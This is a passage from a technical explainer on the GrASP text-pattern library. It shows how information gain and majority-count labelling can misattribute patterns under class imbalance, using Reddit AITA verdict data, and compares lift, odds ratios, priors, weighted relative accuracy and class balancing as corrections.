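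Forman's broader comparison covered twelve measures and 229 classification problems, with an average of 31 negative texts for every positive one. He trained a support vector machine, one of the strongest text classifiers of the time, on the words each measure selected. Information gain was the best measure for selecting only 20 to 50 words, and it was most often near the top for precision. For F1, it came within 1% of the best result on 40% of the problems, compared with 65% for bi-normal separation, a measure Forman proposed.

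Bi-normal separation compares the share of positive texts that contain a word with the share of negative texts that do. It converts each share into a position on the normal curve and takes the distance between the two positions. The calculation does not use the class sizes. Its lead was widest in the most uneven tenth of the problems, those with more than 67 negative texts per positive one, where it also beat information gain on precision.

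These experiments measured how well a classifier performs with the selected words, not whether a person learns more from one list than from another, so they are indirect evidence about explanations. They show that a word's rank under information gain reflects the class balance as well as the word. In a GrASP list for a rare class, most of the top patterns will probably favour that class, and patterns against it may exist even if none are listed.

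### An average over all texts

An information-gain score is the average reduction in uncertainty over all the texts, including those that don't match the pattern. In the documentation's example, the score is 0.107 bits, and nearly all of it comes from the 233 matching texts, about a quarter of the collection. Their uncertainty falls by 0.392 bits, from 0.992 to 0.600, while that of the 630 other texts falls by 0.002.

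The formula that Zheng and colleagues give for information gain takes this down to the individual text. It is equivalent to the one above, and compares each of the four counts with the count one would expect if the pattern and the class were unrelated. With *n* for the actual count, *e* for the expected count and *N* for the number of texts, it becomes:

IG = sum over the four groups of (*n* / *N*) × log₂(*n* / *e*)

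The logarithm is the number of bits saved for each text in the group.

| Group | Texts | Expected if unrelated | Bits saved per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match, positive | 199 | 128.8 | +0.628 |
| Match, negative | 34 | 104.2 | −1.616 |
| No match, positive | 278 | 348.2 | −0.325 |
| No match, negative | 352 | 281.8 | +0.321 |

The savings are below zero in two of the groups, the 34 negative texts that mention Jesus and the 278 positive texts that don't. For these 312 of the 863 texts, more than a third, the pattern makes the right class look less likely than the base rate did. The weighted average is still positive, as it always is when pattern and class are related, but the loss on a single text can be as large as 1.6 bits.

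The library's web page has what Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues call an example-centric view, for explaining a single prediction. It highlights words in green where only positive patterns match, red where only negative ones do, and purple where both match, and it lists every pattern behind a highlighted word. The scores beside those patterns still come from the whole collection. For a text that matches "a type of jesus", the pattern's precision of 85.4% is more informative than its score, but even the precision applies only if nothing else is known about the text.

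### Scores of overlapping patterns do not add up

Two patterns that match exactly the same texts each get the full score, even though the second adds no information to the first. Forman points out that every measure in his study has this limitation. If a collection contained ten copies of a useful feature, selecting features by any of these measures would pick all ten.

Partial overlap is more common, and GrASP's filter for near-duplicates leaves much of it in place. Suppose two patterns in the 863 texts each match 100 positive texts and no negative ones, with 70 texts in common. Each scores 0.108 bits, for a sum of 0.216, but together they match only 130 different texts and have a joint information gain of 0.144 bits. Their normalised mutual information is 0.39, low enough for the filter to keep both in the list.

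In the documentation's list, the pattern after "a type of jesus" is "a type of christian". The documentation does not give counts for the second pattern, but a text that mentions one is likely to mention the other. Zimmermann and Nijssen note that the highest-scoring patterns usually include many that cover almost the same texts. They warn that when a classifier lets such patterns vote, the patterns can reinforce one another far beyond their real usefulness. A reader who counts the lines about religion in a list can overestimate religion's importance in the same way.

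The sum can also be too low. Suppose there are four equally common reviews, "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", and the first and last are positive. The word "not" appears in one positive and one negative review, so its information gain is zero. The same is true of "good". But knowing whether each word is present determines the class, a gain of 1 bit. The pattern "not" followed by "good" scores 0.311. A greedy search can miss this kind of combination because neither word would be selected for the alphabet on its own score.

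One could in principle measure the information gain of a whole list of patterns by treating each combination of matches as a separate group. This works for two or three patterns. With 100 patterns, the possible combinations outnumber the texts in any collection, and many texts would be alone in their group. A group of one text has no entropy, so the calculated gain would approach its maximum even if the patterns were meaningless. A more practical test is to train a classifier on the patterns, as Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did with logistic regression, and measure how well it predicts the classes of texts not used in training.

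## Why can a pattern be credited to the wrong class?

The GrASP library can credit a pattern to the wrong class because it compares the number of texts the pattern matches in each class without adjusting for class size. If one class is much larger, most patterns match more texts from that class, even patterns that match a larger share of the smaller class. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues encountered this problem in their study of moral judgement on Reddit, and their tables contain the best-documented examples.

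### The forum and its verdicts

On the forum r/AmITheAsshole, people post about a quarrel and commenters judge them, starting each reply with one of four tags: NTA ("not the asshole"), YTA ("you are the asshole"), NAH ("no assholes here") or ESH ("everyone sucks here"). After 18 days, the post officially takes the tag of its top comment. That tag is the post's true label, though it may differ from what most commenters thought.

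The researchers downloaded 97,000 posts from a public dataset that O'Brien describes in *AITA for making this?* (2020). She had kept only posts with a score of at least 3 and a standard verdict, which excluded one-off rulings such as "the pizza is the asshole". Like O'Brien, the researchers merged the four standard verdicts into two classes, favourable to the poster (NTA and NAH) and unfavourable (YTA and ESH). Around 75% of the posts have a favourable verdict.

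The researchers then drew 5,000 posts at random, put the favourable ones in GrASP's positive list and the unfavourable ones in the negative list, and searched for patterns. They published five rows of the result, of which these are the first four:

| Pattern | Class | Favourable posts | Unfavourable posts | Score | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A type of "ma" (words for a mother) | Pos | 829 | 204 | 0.005 | 0.803 |
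| A type of parent | Pos | 1,441 | 405 | 0.005 | 0.781 |
| The word "edit" | Pos | 564 | 305 | 0.005 | 0.649 |
| The word "rent" | Pos | 197 | 29 | 0.004 | 0.872 |

The fifth is a rare pattern that matches 28 favourable posts and no unfavourable ones.

All the scores are very low. The best patterns remove about 0.6% of the uncertainty about a post's verdict. The verdicts are also hard to predict by other means. The researchers' BERT classifier was right 62% of the time, less often than a program that labelled every post favourable. O'Brien had also reached 62% with a logistic regression on word counts.

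### The word "edit"

The word "edit" occurs in 869 of the 5,000 posts, and 564 of those are favourable, so the library credits it to the favourable class with a precision of 64.9%. But about three quarters of all posts are favourable, so a post containing "edit" is less likely to be favourable than a post picked at random. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues point this out and warn that GrASP "blindly associates each pattern with the class that contains it the most".

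The exact base rate in the sample is unpublished, but it can be calculated from the scores, because each score depends only on the match counts, the sample size and the base rate. All five published scores fit a sample in which 73.1% to 73.4% of posts are favourable. At 75%, "edit" would have scored 0.008 instead of 0.005. The BERT classifier's published precision and recall imply a similar share, 72% to 73%, in the posts used to test it.

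With a rounded base rate of 73%, the full counts for "edit" are:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Share unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "edit" | 564 | 305 | 35.1% |
| Does not contain "edit" | 3,086 | 1,045 | 25.3% |
| All posts | 3,650 | 1,350 | 27.0% |

The word "edit" appears in 15.5% of favourable posts and 22.6% of unfavourable ones. The odds of finding it in an unfavourable post (305 to 1,045) are about 1.6 times the odds for a favourable one (564 to 3,086). It is therefore evidence of an unfavourable verdict, though not strong evidence.

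The difference is too large to attribute to chance. The chi-square statistic for these counts is 35. If the word and the verdict were unrelated, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty, and it would reach 35 so rarely that even a search through many thousands of candidates would probably not find one that did.

O'Brien had already come across "edit" in an earlier version of the dataset, with about 63,000 posts. It was one of the five most informative words by chi-square, along with "mom", "wife", "mother" and "dad". She attributes this to people going back and editing their posts after being judged in the wrong. If she is right, "edit" is often a reaction to the replies, so it can't have influenced them. She had tried to remove edits that gave away the verdict, such as an admission of guilt, but left the others in.

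*AITA Generating Moral Judgements of the Crowd with Reasoning* (2023) and *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) both describe deleting edits and updates from the forum's posts before analysis. A reader who took the "edit" row as advice on how to win a favourable verdict would get the direction of the association wrong, and probably the order of events too.

Mentioning a mother ("ma") raises the favourable share from 73% to 80%, while "edit" lowers it to 65%. The table gives both patterns the same class and the same score. Their rows differ mainly in precision, 0.803 against 0.649, so a reader would naturally take "edit" for a less reliable sign of the same class.

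### "You" in the comments

Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues also built a dataset of comments. They collected about 30 million and kept the roughly 600,000 that replied directly to a post, had a rating of at least 3 and stated a verdict. They deleted the verdict tags from the text so that the tags would not reveal the answer. About 66% of these comments side with the person who posted.

In a list made from the true labels of 5,000 comments, the library credited the word "you" and the question mark to the favourable class. The researchers reversed both assignments by hand. They did the same for a narrower pattern, "you" as the grammatical subject of a verb, as in "you ignored her" but not "she ignored you".

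| Pattern | Favourable comments | Unfavourable comments | Precision for favourable | Favourable share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "you" | 2,384 | 1,392 | 0.631 | about 66% |
| A question mark | 563 | 449 | 0.556 | about 66% |
| "You" as subject | 2,056 | 1,400 | 0.595 | about 65% |

The researchers printed the last row twice, in the main text as a result for the true labels and in the appendix as a result for the labels BERT predicted. The appendix is probably right, because the row's score is 0.020, while the highest score in the appendix's list for the true labels is 0.009. The same applies to the row for "because" closely followed by "you", which they printed beside it both times.

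The pattern is credited to the wrong class whichever labels the row describes. Its score implies that about 64.7% of the comments in the sample were favourable, so the pattern matches about 64% of favourable comments and 79% of unfavourable ones. The higher rate among unfavourable comments makes sense because people who blame someone usually tell them what they did. But supportive comments also address the person who posted, and there are nearly twice as many of them, so more of the matches are favourable.

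The researchers describe the patterns they corrected as "arguably indicative" of an unfavourable verdict, and give no numerical rule. This judgement works when a pattern's meaning suggests its direction, as with "you". It is less reliable for a word like "edit", which has no obvious connection with blame. In the posts table, "edit" kept its original class, and the fact that this class is misleading is explained only in the text.

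### The condition for a wrong class

Suppose *b* is the base rate of the larger class, and *q* is the share of a pattern's matches that belong to that class. Majority-count labelling credits the pattern to the larger class whenever *q* is above one half. The pattern is evidence for that class only when *q* is above *b*. The credited class is therefore wrong whenever:

1/2 < *q* < *b*

For "edit", *q* is 0.649, which is between one half and *b* (about 0.73). If *q* is below one half, the pattern matches more texts in the smaller class and also makes that class more likely, so the label is right. The label is also right if *q* is above *b*. The library can therefore present evidence for the smaller class as evidence for the larger one, but never the reverse.

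Equivalently, the library credits a pattern to the smaller class only if the pattern is more than *b* / (1 − *b*) times as common there as in the larger class, where *b* / (1 − *b*) is the ratio of the larger class's size to the smaller's. But a pattern is evidence for the smaller class if it is more common there at all. Unfavourable posts contain "edit" about 1.5 times as often as favourable ones, but the library did not credit it to them because the threshold was 2.7.

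The range of wrongly credited patterns widens as the classes become more uneven:

| Texts | Share of the larger class | Values of *q* that lead to a wrong class | How many times as common a pattern must be in the smaller class to be credited to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal classes | 50% | none | 1 |
| The documentation's 863 texts | 55.3% | 50% to 55.3% | 1.2 |
| Reddit comments | 66% | 50% to 66% | 1.9 |
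| Reddit posts | 73% | 50% to 73% | 2.7 |
| SMS messages | 86.6% | 50% to 86.6% | 6.5 |
| The 2017 claim data | 97.5% | 50% to 97.5% | 39 |

The claim data has about 2,000 claims among 80,500 sentences. Suppose a pattern matched 200 of the claims and 300 of the other sentences. A match would raise the chance of a claim from 2.5% to 40%, sixteen times the base rate, so the pattern would be very useful for finding claims. Yet the library would print "Neg" beside it, with a precision of 0.600. It would also report recall for the wrong class, 0.4% instead of 10%.

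Filtering patterns by precision can make this error worse. In two of their experiments, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues kept only patterns with a precision of at least 75%. This was reasonable because they had made the two classes equal in size, noting that precision might otherwise be biased towards the larger class. With the claim data, a pattern that raised the probability of a claim from 2.5% to 25% would pass the same filter as a precise sign of a non-claim, because 75% of its matches would be non-claims.

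The wrongly credited patterns in a ranked list also tend to be the more serious cases. Patterns with a precision close to the base rate score too low to be listed, so most of the wrongly credited patterns that remain are real evidence for the smaller class. When a class is very rare, nearly all the top patterns in its list can be signs of that class, and the library could credit most of them to the wrong class.

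### Why a trained classifier is not affected

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni trained a logistic regression on GrASP patterns without giving it the class that GrASP had printed for each pattern, so a wrong class could not affect the model.

The counts for "edit" illustrate this. A logistic regression predicting unfavourable verdicts from this word alone would learn a constant of −1.08 and a weight of +0.47. For a post without "edit", the constant alone gives a 25% probability of an unfavourable verdict. For a post with the word, adding the weight gives a total of −0.61, which corresponds to 35%. The constant reflects how common unfavourable verdicts are, so the weight represents only the difference that the word makes. The weight is positive because "edit" makes an unfavourable verdict more likely.

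The library can also produce inputs that include the printed class, by recording whether each matched pattern is positive or negative. The wrong sign for "edit" would still not harm the regression's predictions, because it would be the same in every post and the regression would learn a weight with the opposite sign to cancel it.

A program that counted each pattern's printed class as a vote would have no such protection. On the claim data, a sentence could match several patterns that each made it much more likely to be a claim, and the program might count all of them as votes against that class.

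### Why a person is easily misled

A person reading the list sees only the printed class and the numbers beside it, and has no training step to correct them. The colours on the library's web page add to the problem. In the Reddit data, the word "edit" would appear in green wherever no negative pattern matched it, as if it counted in the author's favour.

The data-mining paper *Beyond Market Baskets* (Brin, Motwani and Silverstein, 1997) described the same mistake long before GrASP. In its hypothetical grocery store, 90% of customers buy coffee, 25% buy tea and 20% buy both. This means that 80% of tea buyers also buy coffee, so they are less likely to buy it than customers overall. A rule that tea buyers are likely to buy coffee is therefore misleading, even though most of them do. The shortfall is proportionally the same for "edit", since 80% is 0.89 of 90% and 64.9% is 0.89 of 73%.

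In the store example, 93% of the customers who don't buy tea buy coffee, and that figure settles the question. A row in a GrASP table has no corresponding figure for the texts that don't match the pattern, so the reader has to calculate it from the class totals.

Psychologists have found that people are poor at this kind of correction. In experiments described in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory*, people pressed a button that had no effect on a green light. They were more likely to overestimate their control over the light when it came on often.

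Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024), in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, found a similar effect with an imaginary medicine. The medicine made no difference in any condition. In one, for example, 16 of 20 treated patients recovered, and so did 16 of 20 untreated ones. The researchers varied how common recovery and treatment were. Participants rated the medicine's effectiveness at 44 out of 100 on average when either was common, and at 25 when either was rare. The frequency of recovery affected ratings more than the frequency of treatment did.

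Treatment corresponds to the pattern in a pattern table, and recovery to the class. The comparison is indirect, because the participants saw the patients one at a time rather than in a table of totals. Still, it suggests that people will see a connection between a pattern and a common class even where there is none.

### When the larger count is what someone needs

Most posts containing "edit" are favourable, which matters when guessing the verdict on a post from that word alone. The best guess is then favourable, and it would be right 65% of the time. The logistic regression above would make the same guess, because it gives an unfavourable verdict a probability of only 35%.

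Precision also matters when acting on each match takes time or money. An editor who plans to read every sentence a pattern matches needs to know what share of them will be claims, whatever the base rate. Brin and colleagues accept that the 80% figure for tea and coffee could interest a shop, since a rule has to be true often enough to make a marketing campaign worthwhile. They object to giving the figure alone, which they call "at best incomplete information and at worst misleading".

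But the pattern doesn't change the best guess. With no information about a post, the best guess is also that it is favourable, and that guess is right 73% of the time. Finding any pattern in the wrongly credited range leaves the best guess the same and only makes it less certain.

The word "indicative" does not distinguish between these two uses. In 2017, Shnarch, Levy and colleagues described a negative pattern as one whose presence makes the target less likely. By that definition, "edit" is a negative pattern for favourable verdicts, although the library built on their algorithm prints "Pos" beside it.

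## How can the credited class be corrected?

The simplest correction is to compare a pattern's precision with the base rate of the class printed beside it. If the precision is below the base rate, the pattern is evidence for the other class. For the word "edit" in the Reddit posts, precision for the favourable class is 0.649 and the base rate is about 0.73, so "edit" is evidence for the unfavourable class.

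The same rule reproduces the three corrections that Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues made by hand in their comment data, because all three patterns have a precision below the base rate.

Applying the rule does not require running GrASP again. Information gain ignores direction, so the printed class does not affect a search that uses information gain. The results file that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues describe in the documentation contains the sizes of the two lists and each pattern's match counts, which are all the data the rule needs.

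The comparison shows the direction of the association but gives little information about its strength. In *Increasing the Interpretability of Rules Induced from Imbalanced Data*, Napierała, Stefanowski and Szczęch recommend Bayesian confirmation measures, which show both. They are positive when a match makes the class more likely than its base rate, zero when it makes no difference, and negative when it makes the class less likely. One such measure subtracts the class's share among non-matching texts from its share among matching texts. For "edit" and the favourable class, that is 64.9% minus 74.7%, or −9.8 percentage points. Napierała and colleagues delete every rule whose value is zero or negative before ranking the rest.

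The measures below always give the same direction for a pattern. They calculate its strength differently, so the patterns at the top of their rankings differ.

### Lift and pointwise mutual information

Lift is a pattern's precision for a class divided by the base rate of that class:

lift = precision / base rate

For "edit", the lift is 0.649 / 0.73 = 0.89 for the favourable class and 0.351 / 0.27 = 1.30 for the unfavourable one, where 1 means no association. A post containing the word is therefore 1.3 times as likely as the average post to have an unfavourable verdict.

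Pointwise mutual information is the base-2 logarithm of lift, so it is zero when there is no association. For "edit", it is −0.17 bits for the favourable class and +0.38 bits for the unfavourable one. These values are the bits lost or saved on each matching text, and information gain averages such losses and savings over the whole collection.

Within one class, lift ranks patterns in the same order as precision, because it divides every precision by the same number. Rare patterns can therefore rank high. A phrase that occurred in only one post, an unfavourable one, would have a lift of 3.70, compared with 1.30 for "edit", which is based on 869 posts.

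The highest possible lift also differs between classes. It is 1 divided by the class's base rate, or 1.37 for favourable verdicts and 3.70 for unfavourable ones. A lift of 1.30 is close to the maximum for favourable verdicts but modest for unfavourable ones, so a list that mixes both classes shouldn't be sorted by lift.

### The odds ratio

The odds ratio compares the odds of a class with and without the pattern. Among posts that contain "edit", the odds of an unfavourable verdict are 305 to 564, or 0.541. Among the other posts, they are 1,045 to 3,086, or 0.339. The odds ratio is therefore 1.60 for the unfavourable class and the reciprocal, 0.63, for the favourable class. The natural logarithm of 1.60 is 0.47, which is the weight that the logistic regression in the previous section learned for "edit".

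Unlike lift, the odds ratio doesn't depend on the size of the classes. *Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table* (2019) describes the ratio as "invariant to scaling of rows or columns". If the collection had three times as many favourable posts and the same share of them contained "edit", the lift for the unfavourable class would rise from 1.30 to 1.39, but the odds ratio would still be 1.60. *Size invariant measures of association* proves that any measure that is unaffected by rescaling either the rows or the columns of such a table can depend only on odds ratios.

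The odds ratio is easy to misread, since odds 1.6 times as high do not make a verdict 1.6 times as likely. It also becomes infinite when a pattern matches no texts in one class and, like lift, tends to be most extreme for rare patterns. A common remedy is to require a minimum count. *ThaiTrees* (2026), which uses the log odds ratio to find the typical vocabulary of different kinds of Thai text, keeps only words with at least 10,000 occurrences on both sides of the comparison, because rare words would otherwise fill the top of the ranking.

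A minimum count removes the worst cases, but words with counts just above the minimum then tend to fill the top of the list. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) makes this objection and proposes a different solution.

### Adding a prior

Monroe and colleagues looked for words that separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches about abortion. The odds of a Republican using "baby" or a related form were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative. The odds ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4, but probably tells us little. Estimates for rare words can be far from the truth because they are based on few occurrences.

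Their solution starts by adding imaginary observations to both groups, in which every word has its usual frequency. These observations, called a prior, pull each estimate towards "no difference". They affect rare words most, because those words have few real occurrences to outweigh them. Dividing the log odds ratio by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, then gives a z-score. Values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to arise by chance for a single word chosen in advance.

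Monroe and colleagues counted occurrences of words, whereas a GrASP pattern either matches a text or doesn't. *Identifying attributions of causality in political text* (2025) sets out the calculation as a table of present and absent counts, which can be adapted to patterns. Suppose the analyst adds α imaginary texts to each class and the pattern's coverage is *c*. Then α*c* of them match the pattern and α(1 − *c*) don't. If *m* and *r* are the resulting numbers of matching and remaining texts in each class:

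log odds ratio = ln[(*m*₁ / *r*₁) / (*m*₂ / *r*₂)]

standard error = √(1/*m*₁ + 1/*r*₁ + 1/*m*₂ + 1/*r*₂)

With 100 imaginary posts per class, about 17 of which contain "edit", the odds ratio for the unfavourable class falls only slightly, from 1.60 to 1.56, and the z-score is 5.7.

The prior makes much more difference to the rare pattern, which picks up phrases such as "sister in law" and matches 28 favourable posts and no unfavourable ones. The prior reduces its odds ratio from infinity to about 20. The z-score is then only 2.2, because the estimate for the unfavourable class rests on the roughly half a post that the prior adds.

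The strength of the prior is a matter of judgement. With 1,000 imaginary posts per class instead of 100, the odds ratio of the in-law pattern drops to 3.0, but that of "edit" also drops, to 1.36. How the prior distributes the added counts across words matters too. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) adds the same small constant to every word, while *X-Blocks* (2026) bases the added counts on each word's frequency in the whole collection. When Monroe and colleagues switched from a constant to real frequencies, "the", "of" and "not" dropped out of the top Republican words, and words such as "infant" and "brutal" replaced them.

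An estimate needs a margin of error even when it uses a prior. *Identifying attributions of causality in political text* compared how often news sources mention a word as a cause and as an effect. For "Hamas" in BBC coverage, the log odds ratio was 7.99, the largest in the results table, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −10.51 to 26.48. The CNN figure was only 1.75, but it is much better evidence that the word appears more often as a cause than as an effect, because its interval, from 1.02 to 2.49, excludes zero.

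### Weighted relative accuracy

Subgroup discovery, a branch of data mining, looks for parts of a dataset where the mix of classes is unusual. One of its standard measures is weighted relative accuracy:

weighted relative accuracy = coverage × (precision − base rate)

For "edit", this is 0.174 × (0.649 − 0.73) = −0.014 for the favourable class and +0.014 for the unfavourable class. Multiplying by the number of texts converts the favourable figure to a shortfall of about 70 posts. If "edit" were unrelated to the verdict, about 634 of the 869 posts containing it would be favourable, but only 564 are.

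This measure favours common patterns. The pattern for words meaning a parent matches 93 more favourable posts than expected, although a match raises the chance of a favourable verdict by only five percentage points. "Rent" raises it by 14 percentage points but matches 32 more favourable posts than expected, because far fewer posts contain it.

Weighted relative accuracy is also proportional to the difference between the pattern's match rates in the two classes. Monroe and colleagues tried that difference on the Senate speeches and got lists headed by "to" for Democrats and "the" for Republicans. Very common words can differ noticeably in frequency by chance alone. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), which compares human and machine-written text, similarly distinguishes ratios, which pick out extreme and often rare words, from differences, which pick out large changes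 in volume.

*An Analysis of Rule Evaluation Metrics* (Fürnkranz and Flach) shows that the common measures for rules are equivalent either to precision or to a weighted difference between the numbers of positive and negative texts that a rule matches. Weighted relative accuracy is one such difference. In the Reddit sample, it counts each unfavourable match 2.7 times, because there are 2.7 favourable posts for every unfavourable one. "Edit" matches 564 favourable posts and 305 unfavourable ones, so majority-count labelling credits it to the favourable class. Weighting raises the unfavourable count to 825, so the weighted comparison credits "edit" to the unfavourable class.

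### Balancing the classes

Another approach is to make the classes equal in size before running GrASP, usually by downsampling, or discarding texts at random from the larger class. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did this in their experiment with 20Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. With equal classes, the base rate is 50%, so a pattern always supports the class in which it has more matches.

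In the Reddit sample, downsampling would keep all 1,350 unfavourable posts and 1,350 of the 3,650 favourable ones. About 209 of the favourable posts kept would contain "edit", compared with 305 of the unfavourable ones. The library would then credit the word to the unfavourable class, with a precision of about 59%.

Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues saw a similar change when they tested their BERT classifier on a rebalanced set of posts. Its precision for unfavourable verdicts rose from 0.38 to 0.59, while its recall stayed at 0.62. Precision rose because there were fewer favourable posts to mistake for unfavourable ones, not because the classifier recognised unfavourable posts any better.

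Downsampling would discard 2,300 of the 5,000 posts here, and about 95% of the sentences in the claim data that Shnarch, Levy and colleagues used in 2017. The results also depend on which texts are kept. In most random draws, between 188 and 230 of the remaining favourable posts would contain "edit", giving a precision between 57% and 62%. That variation is tolerable, but the in-law pattern could keep from about 5 to 15 of its 28 matches. Repeating the draw several times would show which patterns are stable.

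After balancing, the figures also no longer describe the original collection. The coverage of "edit" rises from 17.4% to 19.0%, and its information gain rises from 0.005 to 0.006 bits. A real post containing "edit" still has a 35% chance of an unfavourable verdict, even though the precision after balancing is 59%.

Reweighting has the same effect on the balance without discarding anything. Each unfavourable post counts as 2.7 posts, so that both classes have the same total weight. The weighted precision for "edit" is again 59%, this time with no variation from random selection. It can be calculated directly from the match rates in the two classes:

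balanced precision = 22.6% / (22.6% + 15.5%) = 59%

Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues used reweighting to train BERT on the posts, but ran GrASP on an ordinary random sample. The library has no setting for text weights, but it accepts a custom function for scoring patterns, which could calculate information gain from weighted counts. The weighted figures would still describe a hypothetical collection with equal classes. Weighting also adds no evidence, so standard errors have to come from the real counts.

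Balancing or reweighting the classes before the search can change which patterns GrASP finds, because information gain depends on class sizes. Correcting the printed class after the search is simpler and keeps the same patterns, so it is enough for someone who only wants to fix which class each pattern is credited to.

### Five patterns compared

The table shows each measure for the five patterns that Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues published for the posts' true labels. The library credited all five to the favourable class. Every measure here refers to that class, which has a base rate of 73%. The z-score uses 100 imaginary posts per class.

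| | Mother ("ma") | Parent | "edit" | "rent" | In-law phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable posts matched | 829 | 1,441 | 564 | 197 | 28 |
| Unfavourable posts matched | 204 | 405 | 305 | 29 | 0 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Precision minus base rate (points) | +7.3 | +5.1 | −8.1 | +14.2 | +27.0 |
| Lift | 1.10 | 1.07 | 0.89 | 1.19 | 1.37 |
| Pointwise mutual information (bits) | +0.14 | +0.10 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.45 |
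| Odds ratio, no prior | 1.65 | 1.52 | 0.63 | 2.60 | infinite |
| z-score with prior | +5.7 | +6.0 | −5.7 | +4.6 | +2.2 |
| Weighted relative accuracy | +0.015 | +0.019 | −0.014 | +0.006 | +0.002 |
| Balanced precision | 60% | 57% | 41% | 72% | 100% |

Only "edit" changes direction, and it does so under every measure. The ranking of the other four depends on the measure. Lift ranks the in-law phrases first, then "rent", the mother pattern and the parent pattern, while weighted relative accuracy reverses that order. "Edit" and the mother pattern are almost tied on weighted relative accuracy if we ignore direction, and a small change in the rounded base rate would swap them.

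The choice of measure should depend on what the reader wants to know. Precision beside the base rate is best for judging a single matching text, and lift expresses the same comparison as a ratio. The odds ratio is better for comparing collections with different class sizes. Weighted relative accuracy shows which patterns account for the largest surplus of texts in a class. The z-score shows how well the data support the direction, but it doesn't measure strength, because it grows with the amount of data. With 100 times as many texts in the same proportions, the z-score for "edit" would be roughly ten times as high.

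Balanced precision also changes which patterns pass a filter. Four of the five patterns would pass a 75% precision threshold for the favourable class before balancing, but only the rarest would afterwards, because a pattern must then be at least three times as common in one class as in the other.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a pattern can be evidence for several of them at once. Cerf, Gay and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter-free classification in multi-class imbalanced data sets*, give an example with 100 items in three classes:

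| Class | Items | Items matched | Share of matches | Lift | Weighted relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0 | −0.090 |
| 2 | 75 | 40 | 89% | 1.19 | +0.063 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 11% | 2.22 | +0.028 |

Majority-count labelling would credit the pattern to class 2. A match makes class 2 more likely, but it makes class 3 more than twice as likely, and every item in class 3 matches. The class with the highest match rate, here class 3, always has the highest lift. Weighted relative accuracy is higher for class 2 because that class has more of the surplus matches.

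Comparing each class with all the others combined can hide this. The pattern matches 53% of class 2 and 20% of the other items, a ratio of 2.7. For class 3 the figures are 100% and 42%, a ratio of 2.4, so class 2 scores higher. Much of its advantage comes from class 1, which has no matches. Cerf and colleagues instead require a pattern to be common in one class and sufficiently rare in each of the others. By that standard, the example pattern might not be credited to any single class.

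The GrASP library accepts only two lists, so a user with more than two classes has to combine some of them or run a separate search for each pair. Information gain works with any number of classes. Weighted relative accuracy needs a small change because its values across the classes always add up to zero, as they do in the table apart from rounding. Abudawood and Flach, in *Evaluation Measures for Multi-class Subgroup Discovery*, therefore average the absolute values, which gives 0.06 here. That average can rank patterns, but the direction still has to come from each class's signed value.

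### What a pattern table should print

A sound table would give the matches in each class along with the class totals, so that a reader can check everything else. It would name the class that a match makes more likely and print the precision for that class next to its base rate. It would also include an odds ratio with a confidence interval, and keep information gain as a measure of how much the pattern tells us across the whole collection. Three of the Reddit patterns would look like this, with odds ratios calculated using the same prior as before:

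| Pattern | Class made more likely | Favourable posts matched (of 3,650) | Unfavourable posts matched (of 1,350) | Precision | Base rate | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "edit" | Unfavourable | 564 (15.5%) | 305 (22.6%) | 35.1% | 27% | 1.56 (1.34 to 1.81) | 0.005 |
| "rent" | Favourable | 197 (5.4%) | 29 (2.1%) | 87.2% | 73% | 2.40 (1.66 to 3.48) | 0.004 |
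| In-law phrases | Favourable | 28 (0.8%) | 0 (0%) | 100% | 73% | 20 (1.4 to 280) | 0.003 |

If the interval includes 1, the class column should read "unclear".

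## Do the patterns describe the data or the classifier?

The patterns describe whichever labels the user gave GrASP, so only a list made from predicted labels concerns the classifier.

Other explanation methods also replace the true labels with predicted ones. In *ReasonX* (2026), a decision tree explains an opaque model when it is trained on the model's predicted classes instead of the original ones. *CFIRE*, by Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), extracts rules from classifiers of tabular data. The paper stresses that these rules explain the predicted class, not the true one, which it treats as unknown. A run on predicted labels therefore needs no human labels and works on any texts the classifier can process.

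Comparing the two lists shows where the classifier differs from the people it learned from, which neither list shows alone. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues published both lists for the Reddit posts.

### The classifier's labels

The researchers took BERT, which was pretrained on general text, and fine-tuned it on 80% of the 97,000 posts. It was 62% accurate on both the original test set and a rebalanced one, where guessing would be right half the time, so it had learned a little about the verdicts.

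Giving unfavourable posts extra weight during training affected how often the classifier predicted each class. It correctly labelled 62% of the posts in each class. In a sample of 5,000 posts, of which 3,650 (73%) have favourable verdicts, it would correctly label about 2,263 posts as favourable and wrongly label 513 of the other 1,350 as favourable. That makes 2,776 favourable predictions, or 56%. All five published pattern scores for the predicted labels also fit a sample in which about 56% of predictions are favourable.

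Alhassan, Zhang and Schlegel (2022), in *‘Am I the Bad One’?*, trained several models without such weighting, on a later collection of the forum's posts in their natural proportions. One model, ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, labelled all 27,680 test posts favourable and was right 78% of the time. A GrASP run on those predictions would find nothing, because labels that never vary have no entropy. Their BERT model labelled only 377 posts unfavourable, so no pattern could have scored above 0.10 bits.

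### A higher score and a lower precision

Two patterns appear in both of the published lists for posts. One is "a type of parent":

| | True labels | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable posts matched | 1,441 | 1,288 |
| Unfavourable posts matched | 405 | 579 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| Base rate of the favourable class | 73% | 56% |
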